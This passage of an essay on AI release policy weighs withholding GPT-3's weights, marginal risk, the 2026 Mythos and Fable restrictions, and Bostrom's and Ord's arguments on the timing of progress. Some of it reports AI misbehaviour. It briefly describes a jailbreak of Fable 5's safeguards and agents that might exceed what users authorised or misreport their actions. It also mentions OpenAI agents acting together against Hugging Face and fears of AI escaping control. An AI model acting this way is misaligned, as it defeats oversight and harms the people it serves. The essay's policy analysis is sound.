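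People can also gain from a model without having its weights. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) tracked 168,553 authors of preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. Those who seemed to have started writing with language models then posted more papers. The increase was largest for people with Asian names at Asian institutions, who posted 38% to 89% more depending on the archive. Most of these authors presumably used ChatGPT or similar closed products. But the study is about help with writing, and more papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge.

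### How well the comparison fits GPT-3

| | Celera's genes | Cre-lox mice before July 1998 | GPT-3 before November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What academics needed for access | Acceptance of Celera's contract | A licence from DuPont, with yearly reports | OpenAI's approval, for the API only |
| Nearest way round the restriction | Wait up to two years for the public project | Spend at least 18 months making a mouse | Use a smaller model, or wait until 2022 for one of similar size |
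| Main cost of use once access was free | Ordinary laboratory work | A small fee and laboratory work | For the weights, expensive hardware |

Celera's restrictions on its gene data are the closest match to OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-3. Celera controlled the data for about as long as researchers had to wait for a downloadable model like GPT-3, and its terms for academics were no harsher than OpenAI's. If those terms held back work on Celera's genes, OpenAI's restrictions probably held back some work on GPT-3.

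The mouse study is stronger evidence against the seventeen months when API users needed approval than against withholding GPT-3's weights. The closest equivalent to the mouse agreements was the end of the API waitlist in November 2021. Once scientists had permission, even a new laboratory could afford to try a Cre-lox mouse. Running GPT-3's weights required expensive machines, so releasing them would have helped well-equipped groups more than newcomers.

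Findings about language models also go out of date faster than findings about genes. A link between a gene and a disease stays true, so a year's delay in finding it is a real loss. Much of what people could have learned about GPT-3 lost its value when better models replaced it, except for lessons that carry over to later models, such as how to interpret a model's internal workings. But GPT-3 was a leading model only briefly, so the wait for access used up much of the time when studying it was most valuable.

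The biology results give a rough idea of how large the loss might be. If research on the internal workings of large language models was 25% lower than it would otherwise have been for the 23 months before Meta released OPT-175B, the field would have lost just under six months' worth of that research. The true figure could be lower, because researchers had smaller models to study, or higher, because the API did not let them look inside GPT-3 at all.

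## Did the feared harms appear, and what changes with stronger models?

Preventing serious harm could justify losing several months of research. By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, as it had feared, but had found no evidence that anyone had done so. OpenAI added that it could not know about every threat.

The danger was real. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, after further training on them. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. Suppose the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 had written 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website. The detector would catch 95 of GPT-2's posts, but it would also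 flag 495 posts by people.

Propaganda was therefore feasible and hard to filter out, yet OpenAI didn't find anyone producing it in earnest. Propagandists may have been managing well enough without language models. Howard pointed out in 2019 that influence campaigns had damaged democracy without them.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy at the time, looked back on the decision in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's conclusion that well-founded forecasts of harm do come true at some point, but that people are bad at judging the timing, scale and severity. Clark thought this was a serious problem for anyone using imagined future risks to justify a policy now. Willison notes that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $20 by then, compared with about $50,000 for the Brown University students' copy in 2019.

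### What OpenAI saw people do with GPT-3

OpenAI could see far more of GPT-3's misuse, because every request went through its own computers. In March 2022, almost two years after the private beta began, OpenAI wrote that it had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse the model. Most were trying to use it in ways OpenAI had not prepared for. OpenAI had designed its rules and monitoring around misleading political content, but it also found spam promoting dubious medical products and users acting out racist fantasies, which it had either not anticipated or not expected to be so common. It admitted that it had been slow to deal with some of these uses because it had no clear policy on them.

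OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules, even though they restricted customers who wanted to write long documents. OpenAI came to believe that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

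OpenAI's figure of "hundreds of actors" is hard to interpret because the company did not say how many users it had in total, how much harm the misuse did, or how much misuse it had missed. Liam Porr's blog had already shown that it missed some. OpenAI said it was looking for ways to share statistics on such incidents. It also believed it had reduced harm compared with "a more hands-off approach", but it had not tried one with GPT-3, so it had nothing to compare its results with.

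### Was the restriction needless, or did it work?

We can't tell from GPT-3's record alone whether the critics or the defenders of restriction were right. We would expect OpenAI to have seen spam and bad taste but no disaster if GPT-3 was never very dangerous, and also if it was dangerous but the API kept it under control.

Models of similar strength without the same controls are more informative. By the summer of 2022, people could download GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM and most sizes of OPT, and no company could cut off a spammer who had a copy. If OpenAI's controls had been preventing a large increase in machine-written propaganda, that increase should have started once these models were available. There is no well-documented case of them causing harm on the scale people feared in 2019, which suggests that the controls on GPT-3 were not what prevented it.

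The comparison is imperfect. The largest open models were expensive to run and arrived two years after GPT-3, which gave websites more time to prepare. Nobody monitors what people do with a downloaded model, so many small harms could go unrecorded.

Connor Leahy described some contrary evidence in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). He said a search of Twitter or Amazon reviews for a phrase such as "as a language model built by OpenAI" would find spam accounts whose owners had forgotten to delete it. These spammers were using OpenAI's service despite its controls, when they could have downloaded a model that nobody supervised. Convenience evidently mattered more to them than avoiding supervision. But the search finds only careless spammers, and text from an open model would be much less likely to mention OpenAI.

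OpenAI's controls probably prevented a fair amount of nuisance and some real harm, such as people buying useless medicines. They probably did not prevent a catastrophe, because GPT-3 does not seem to have been capable of causing one.

### What a release adds

Howard's remark about influence campaigns is an early version of an argument about marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do:

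marginal risk = harm if the developer releases the model − harm if it doesn't

Suppose spammers working by hand cause 100 units of harm a year, and with GPT-3's weights they would cause 130. Releasing the weights then adds at most 30 units. If spammers could cause 20 of those 30 anyway, by using a smaller open model or slipping requests past OpenAI's checks, the release adds only 10. Better spam filters might reduce that further.

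TWIML AI's *Assessing the Risks of Open AI Models with Sayash Kapoor* (2024) introduces a paper by Kapoor and colleagues that sets out a framework for assessing the threats from open models and applies it to biological weapons and fake sexual images of real people. The two cases need separate assessments because a model can greatly increase one kind of harm and add almost nothing to another.

GPT-3's weights would have become less useful to spammers and propagandists over time. In June 2020 no other model could write as well, but by July 2022 these users could download BLOOM, so GPT-3's weights would have added very little. OpenAI still had a good commercial reason to keep the weights private, and it did, though preventing misuse was by then a weak reason.

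EleutherAI thought the marginal risk was low even earlier. In *Why release a large language model*, it guessed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would do more than 99% of the damage from such models. It expected those actors to have enough money to train their own, so withholding a model would stop only those who would do little damage. This is plausible for governments running propaganda campaigns. But OpenAI's review is a reminder that the other 99% includes people such as email sellers of dubious pills, who are unlikely to train their own model. The risk from these smaller actors depends on how much harm each can do, which was not much with GPT-3.

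If a whole industry judges models only by their marginal risk, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that adds 5% to the harm already possible. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, and someone who compares each model only with the one before will never find a reason to stop, yet after the tenth release the possible harm has grown by 63%.

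OpenAI used the same reasoning about later models. In 2024 comments to the US government, it said its own study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat had found "no significant marginal risk". It also described working with Microsoft to cut off hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on behalf of foreign states. OpenAI could not have cut them off if they had held the model weights, though they may have switched to another model afterwards.

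In the same comments, OpenAI also suggested that a developer whose model posed severe risks might give defenders access before everyone else. Security researchers often do something similar when they find a flaw in a program, giving its makers time to fix it before publishing. OpenAI assumed that others would eventually have equally capable models, so the purpose was to gain time.

### Time to fix the flaws

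Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the company thought the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. Its partners would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had anything similar. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, reports that Anthropic supplied $100 million in usage credits and that the partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

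Carvão called this a departure from how companies had released their leading models. OpenAI had also chosen GPT-3's first users, but mostly for the products or research they proposed, whereas Anthropic chose organisations whose software very many people depend on.

Extra time helped defenders more than it had with GPT-2. Once engineers fix a flaw in an operating system and users install the update, attackers can no longer use that flaw, but no similar fix stops propaganda from working on readers.

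How much a delay achieves depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose attackers get a similar model after six months, which is about how far open-weight models were behind in cybersecurity that autumn. If defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 53% of the original flaws are left by then. If they fix 30% a month, 12% are left. The same delay is much more useful in the second case.

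Anthropic's "eventual goal", quoted in WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*, was to let users deploy models of this class safely and at scale. According to mythos.one, Anthropic released one to the public on 9 June, two months after the preview. It sold the same underlying model in two forms: Claude Mythos 5 for selected users and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 passed risky questions about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

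### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

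The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. As far as it could tell, the method consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its faults, and had turned up a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a Stanford University security expert who used to run security at Facebook, agreed with this argument about marginal risk. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he reviewed an analysis of the research behind the complaint, which came from Amazon, and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

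The government still had some reason to worry. Anthropic conceded that perfect protection against jailbreaks was probably impossible, and expected that someone would eventually find a method that defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards. A harmless demonstration can be an early sign of a harmful one. But the government published neither this argument nor any evidence for it, so outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified.

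Two weeks later the government also limited OpenAI. Sam Altman told staff that officials wanted GPT-5.6, the company's next model, to go first to a few trusted partners, and would approve access "customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about 20 customers could use it, and the company expected to offer it more widely within weeks.

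On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. For four days, some organisations could use the more dangerous version while nobody could use the safer one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, after eighteen days, and access returned the next day.

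Critics said the limits held back American progress. Stamos thought that if the administration wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". Anthropic argued that if the government held every company to the same standard, new releases would more or less stop. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected mainly to the procedure, in which officials chose a new model's users with "No law. No process. No oversight." Trump had signed an order that month allowing the government to examine models for up to 30 days before release, but participation was voluntary and officials had not worked out the details.

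Defenders of the limits pointed to Anthropic's own statements. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had come to Washington in April and worried everyone by describing Mythos as a cyber weapon, though Sacks accepted that there was "some truth" in the description. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had used the two weeks to bring Fable into line with American interests. OpenAI defended a phased release of its own model because the abilities were new and the risks uncertain, but it did not want government approval of customers to become normal.

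The direct loss of time was small. If outsiders supply a fifth of AI progress and all of them had stopped work for eighteen days, the field would have fallen less than four days behind. Outsiders also had other models to use. The order may have done more harm afterwards. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic trained new filters to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and expected them to also flag more harmless requests for routine coding. Fable 5 probably became harder to use for defending computer systems, the work Anthropic had first restricted Mythos to support.

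Clark had warned of another lasting harm. *GPT2, Five Years On* quotes Clark's view that policy is "a ratchet", because governments seldom give back power once they have it. The June controls ended within three weeks, which looks like a counterexample, but Anthropic's promise to give federal authorities its leading models for testing before release outlasted them. Clark might not object to all of this, because the one recommendation from 2019 that Clark still fully supported was for governments to monitor what AI systems can do.

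### When the danger is the model's own behaviour

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of a new model because its own safety tests raised concerns about what the model might do even when its user had no bad intent. Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* explained that an AI agent should do only what its user has authorised and should report accurately on what it did. If an agent with access to someone's files and accounts fails to do either, it can cause damage before anyone notices.

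GPT-3 raised hardly any such concern because it only returned text, which had no effect until someone copied it, believed it or acted on it. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared OpenAI's decision to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that tests on a single agent might miss problems that appear when many work together, and mentioned an incident in which OpenAI's agents had taken coordinated action against the AI company Hugging Face.

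The researchers disagreed about what this meant for progress. Baronchelli wanted to slow deployment but continue the research needed to understand the risks. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought that "slowing down AI development isn't the point" and that governments should regulate AI development. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford saw momentum for a slowdown, but wanted to know how people would use the time. Barez also thought a company should not be the only judge of its own safety tests.

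By 2026, some people at the leading companies wanted others to slow them down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling the idea of racing ahead at all costs "absurd" once a person understands the stakes. In 2020, critics of restriction could assume that a new model's developers were keen to see its successor, but that was no longer a safe assumption.

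### Withholding a discovery

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to research findings rather than to a model. Their systems had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, and the companies had told the US government. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that they had limited access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause.

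A few days earlier, Anthropic had openly published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers judged in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the American standards, though they expected the attack to improve. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) explains that the withheld findings are separate and concern cryptography now in use. American officials urged people to replace that cryptography faster, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

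The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for disclosing such findings carefully but against slowing the research. In Goldwasser's view, nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If foreign researchers are going to find the same weakness, a pause in America only means that the people who could replace the faulty method hear about it later.

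The argument is strong if others are close behind rather than years away. In late 2026 open-weight models trailed the best public ones by months, so Goldwasser's assumption looks reasonable, although the companies' unreleased models were further ahead. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, so a pause of a few months would not give defenders enough time by itself. More research, however, might show them which systems to replace first.

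OpenAI published the idea behind GPT-3 but withheld the model, whereas in the cryptography case the companies sold access to powerful models and withheld an idea. Ideas are harder to contain in one respect, because the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that something is possible, as Howard observed in 2019. Once people know that AI has found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, others with capable models have a good reason to look for them.

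### Novices in a laboratory

Of the feared harms, biological weapons are the one where a mistake could be worst, so it matters whether AI makes them easier to produce. Most tests measure only a model's knowledge, but Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what people could do. In their randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

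This is close to a direct measurement of marginal risk, because participants were randomly assigned to get the help or not. Models five years newer than GPT-3 did not clearly help beginners with lab work, so GPT-3's weights are very unlikely to have done so in 2020.

The trial is weaker evidence about small effects. Suppose that 10% of participants would succeed without AI and 20% with it. In two groups of about 77, that would be roughly 8 people against 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An AI model could therefore double beginners' success rate and still show "no significant difference" in a trial of this size. The trial also provides no evidence about experts, who need help with different things. The models of late 2026 are also much more capable than those the novices used.

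*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that if models did start to give amateurs significant help, releasing their weights would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is an average over possible outcomes, and most years might bring no deaths while a few bring very many.

The essay's main concern, however, is that far more powerful AI could later escape human control and kill most or all people. Releasing open weights could reduce that risk, because they help safety researchers somewhat more than they help others and make the public more aware of AI. This might outweigh the 100,000 deaths, since with about 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of everyone's death by 0.00125 percentage points would save that many lives in expectation. But nobody can measure a change that small, or even be sure that open weights would reduce the risk rather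 than increase it. The 100,000 deaths are uncertain too, but researchers can at least test the abilities that would lead to them.

### How Leahy's view changed

Leahy's position on releasing models has changed more than once. After rebuilding GPT-2 and deciding not to release it, Leahy helped EleutherAI release much larger models for free, then in March 2022 founded Conjecture, which kept its research private by default. Critics of the company complained in *The CEO has been inconsistent over time regarding his position* that Leahy had gone from one extreme to the other without substantial new evidence or much public explanation.

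Leahy disputed the first half of that criticism. He said EleutherAI had never meant to release everything and had delayed or withheld some of its discoveries. Its published limit on models of unprecedented size supports his account. The critics' point about timing is stronger, because Leahy chose secrecy before ChatGPT appeared and before people widely connected language models to other software.

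By June 2023 they were doing so. Leahy told Clearer Thinking about AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for the next steps towards a goal and then carried them out, such as by searching the web. Its makers' example goal was to make as much money as possible. Leahy did not think AutoGPT was very dangerous yet, but expected later versions to be. If hobbyists ran such systems on their own computers, there would be no off switch. Leahy thought an unpredictable chatbot that says silly things might be acceptable, but an unpredictable system that writes code and manipulates people would not be.

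In Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*, a later interview in German, Leahy gives a more personal reason. He had rebuilt GPT-2 to learn how to make such models safer, and concluded that the work would take the best scientists decades. He also found that the people he worked with in open source did not fundamentally care whether the models were safe. Leahy closed Conjecture in 2026 and joined ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all of humanity combined. He now wants governments to ban its development because he thinks it will be too late to act once it exists.

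Leahy's case for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022 is compatible with his later case for a ban. The case for release depended on the model being weaker than those that companies already had, and on nothing terrible having happened with those stronger models. Neither condition holds for a system stronger than any before it. But Leahy's experience counts against part of EleutherAI's argument. The group had hoped that open models would lead people to work on safety, and Leahy, one of its founders, found that many of them had other interests.

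### Early models that are not low-stakes

GPT-3 was early in that OpenAI had only just built it and did not understand it well. It was also low-stakes, because people could not do very much harm with it. Both facts make the argument for releasing early models appealing, because researchers learn most from a model that nobody yet understands, and they can learn by experiment if mistakes do little harm.

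Claude Mythos Preview was just as early in April 2026, but mistakes with it could have been expensive.

| | GPT-3 in June 2020 | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Convincing short news articles and biased text | Thousands of serious software flaws |
| What misuse could do | Produce spam and propaganda more cheaply | Help attackers break into widely used systems |
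| What defenders could do with extra time | Improve filters and detectors | Fix the flaws before attackers found them |
| What outsiders lost by waiting | The chance to study the model | That chance, and a tool able to do research work |

The last row is one reason restricting strong models is not an easy choice, especially since the developer's own staff may keep using them.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks in context, rather than on ideology or precedent. That approach would have allowed an earlier release of GPT-3's weights and would have justified restricting Mythos Preview. Developers would have to do more than either side asked of them in 2020, because they would have to test a model before knowing how freely outsiders could test it. A company's own tests will miss some problems, as OpenAI's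 did when it prepared for political propaganda but the misuse that appeared was advertisements for pills. With GPT-3, OpenAI could correct such mistakes afterwards with little harm done.

A new model also adds the most risk on the day it is finished, because nobody else has anything as good. GPT-3 added little risk even then, but a model that can break into computer systems may add a great deal. That added risk falls only as defenders fix the vulnerabilities the model can exploit or as other people obtain something equally dangerous.

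## Is faster progress better in the long run?

People who wait for a safer model go without the good AI could do in the meantime, and by late 2026 that was a lot. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to many hard tasks. OpenAI released the proof in October 2026, with a version that a computer can check. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof contained a completely new construction.

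A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 compared the MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

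Delaying these benefits does more harm in medicine than in mathematics. A proof that arrives a few months late is still true, although mathematicians lose time in which they could have built on it. A patient whose doctor misses a serious illness during those months may die. Microsoft's study used simulated cases, so it shows what such a system might do for patients but doesn't measure how many it has helped, and hospitals adopt new tools slowly. But if AI eventually saves many lives every year, each year of delay means that roughly that many people die who could have been saved.

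The critics' last claim requires a good reason to want later systems sooner, and this is one. Whether it is good enough depends on how those lives compare with the risk of an irreversible disaster.

### Speed against survival

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If people could one day settle it and each star supported 10 billion of them, 10²³ people could live there at once. Bostrom counted that many lives as lost for every century of delay, or more than ten trillion per second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

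These numbers seem to call for the fastest possible progress, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Delay only postpones the future, while an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, destroys it. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, the longest delay worth accepting is roughly

reduction in risk × length of the future.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years (0.01 × 1 billion).

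By Bostrom's argument, the delay from restricting GPT-3 would hardly matter. Restriction that set later AI back by 3.6 months, as in the example where outsiders supply a fifth of progress, would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by just 0.00000003 percentage points, and a mistake if it increased the risk by that much, for example by holding up safety research. Nobody can measure an effect so small, or even tell whether it raised or lowered the risk. Bostrom's argument is therefore a reason to care more about safety than speed, but people can't use it to decide whether OpenAI should have released GPT-3.

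The figure of ten million years also depends on several assumptions. One is that humanity could last that long. If it will last only another 10,000 years, the same percentage point is worth a delay of 100 years. Another is that a good life counts just as much when there are already many others. Bostrom also assumed that future lives would be worth living, which he considered a modest assumption because most people already think current lives are.

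The answer depends most on how we treat time. Economists often discount the future, counting a benefit for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, postponing the whole future by four months reduces its value by 1%, so lowering risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about four months. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but it doesn't hold at 3%. According to *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers discounting a different argument for progress, "one based on impatience".

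Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, finds a problem with the case for speed even without discounting. Suppose life keeps improving, so that humanity's last ten decades are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units, or 55 in total. A burst of progress then puts everything one decade ahead. If an asteroid ends humanity on the same date as before, the ten decades are worth 2 to 11 units, or 65 in total, which is a large gain. But if a dangerous invention ends humanity, it now arrives a decade sooner, leaving nine decades worth 2 to 10 units, or 54 in total, which is a slight loss. Ord thinks we know too little about which case we are in to assume that speeding up everything is good.

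Waiting is also risky, because humanity could suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic before advanced AI arrives to help prevent it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these risks against the one-off risk of launching advanced AI. In the model, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by more than that year's other dangers lower the chance of surviving until launch. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent from AI could turn out to be "a rational gamble for humanity". So even someone who cares only about humanity's survival should not want to wait forever.

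### If only people alive now count

Many people doubt that we owe anything to people who may never exist. On a "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because it harms the people who die, not because it prevents future generations from being born. Bostrom recognised in 2003 that this view makes speed more important, because people alive today benefit from a distant future only if technology keeps them alive long enough to see it.

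In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI often make. His reason is that about 170,000 people already die every day.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded and medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

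(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. That is the point at which life expectancy stops rising, not a risk that Bostrom recommends taking. It also depends heavily on the promised medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *p* be the initial risk of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Bostrom finds that the best time to wait, in years, is

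(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no time at all if this is negative. The table applies his formula to several cases.

| Initial risk | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 7 months | Wait 8 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 1.7 years |

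The average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of waiting, so waiting is worthwhile only while safety work lowers the risk from AI by about two percentage points a year. If that risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, it drops by only half a point in the first year, which is too little to justify waiting. If it falls very fast, the safety work is soon done and only a short wait is justified.

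Bostrom then changes the assumptions. People may care less about the thousandth year of their lives than about the next ten, which would justify waiting somewhat longer to launch superintelligence. The wait gets shorter if life after the launch would also be much better. Old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones because they are less likely to live to see a later launch.

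Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to test. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing advanced AI quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before putting it into full use. On this view, a pause in 2020 would have done little for safety. Bostrom says researchers have to work on earlier systems until the finished one exists, which is a reason to let them study models like GPT-3.

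Bostrom did not present this as his overall view. One LessWrong reader complained that *Optimal timing for superintelligence* assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he did not claim the person-affecting view was correct, but that it could be one part of a more complex view. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström read the paper as mostly favouring a rush and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who was 58, worried that AI might kill him before he reached 65, so people can reject the case for speed out of concern for their own lives as well as for future generations.

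### Openness and the room to pause

A late pause is possible only if the leading developer is far enough ahead to stop. Bostrom argued in 2017 that openness, which he defined as promptly publishing code, algorithms and ideas, lets more people use AI and makes progress somewhat faster. It also brings competitors closer together, which would make a late pause harder.

A developer that has a nine-month lead and needs six months to finish its safety controls can pause to do the work and still be ahead. If openness has reduced its lead to three months, a less careful competitor will overtake it during the pause. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one, because only a developer with a comfortable lead can use the slower version and stay ahead.

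Openness also has safety benefits. Bostrom thought developers could fool themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its capabilities, since they get clearer feedback on capabilities. Outsiders could correct that bias, and they might put more of their effort into safety because they have less to gain from making a company's product stronger. And openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, which was one of OpenAI's original reasons for being open.

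Bostrom expected that losing room to pause would matter more than gaining speed, but mainly in the last stages before superintelligence. Code and ideas published long before then would probably have spread anyway. His argument is therefore a weak reason to withhold GPT-3's weights. By 2026 nobody needed a six-year-old model to catch up, so keeping it secret gave the leaders no extra time. The argument applies much better to the best models of 2026 because, as Bostrom now observes, any lead is only a few months.

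One compromise is to share early models and withhold later ones. But Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

### Speeding up the right things

People can try to change the order in which technologies arrive, rather than the speed of AI as a whole. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues recommend delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it, such as defences against a danger, ways of making a risky technology safer, and less risky substitutes. Governments already do this when they support low-emission energy to replace coal and oil. Sandbrink and colleagues trace the idea to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Ord reaches a similar conclusion from his doubts about speeding up everything.

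The approach works only if people can foresee which technologies will reduce risk and can change their timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

By this standard, OpenAI's decisions about GPT-3 look almost backwards. It published the paper, which mostly helped competitors, and withheld the weights, which would mostly have helped people studying the model. If restriction delayed research on understanding models by several months and capability research by only a few weeks, it set back the more protective work more than the more dangerous work.

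Controlling access was also a kind of defence, because it protected people from spam and bad medical advice, though the harm it prevented seems to have been modest. Research is also hard to divide into safe and dangerous kinds. InstructGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3, so it was arguably safer, but it was also a much better product and showed other companies how to make one.

OpenAI could instead have delayed the paper for longer while giving the weights to selected interpretability researchers under contract. It had made a similar arrangement with four research institutions for GPT-2. Sharing the weights this way would have helped only groups that OpenAI chose and that could afford to run the model, but they would not have had to wait two years for someone to copy it.

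### Learning by waiting or by using

People may want to delay a technology because they don't know how harmful it is. Two economic models reach different conclusions about whether this uncertainty justifies delay, mainly because they differ in how people learn about the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and the more capable it is by then, the more damage it would do. Some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to stop using language models even after learning that they harm students.

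Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is disastrous. In the paper's numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then in the others as confidence grows. If the new technology lets output grow by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years.

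If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption because a technology that improves faster also does more damage if it goes wrong. Its largest benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay at the start sacrifices relatively little. This holds only when the potential damage is greater than the benefit; in industries where the damage is smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

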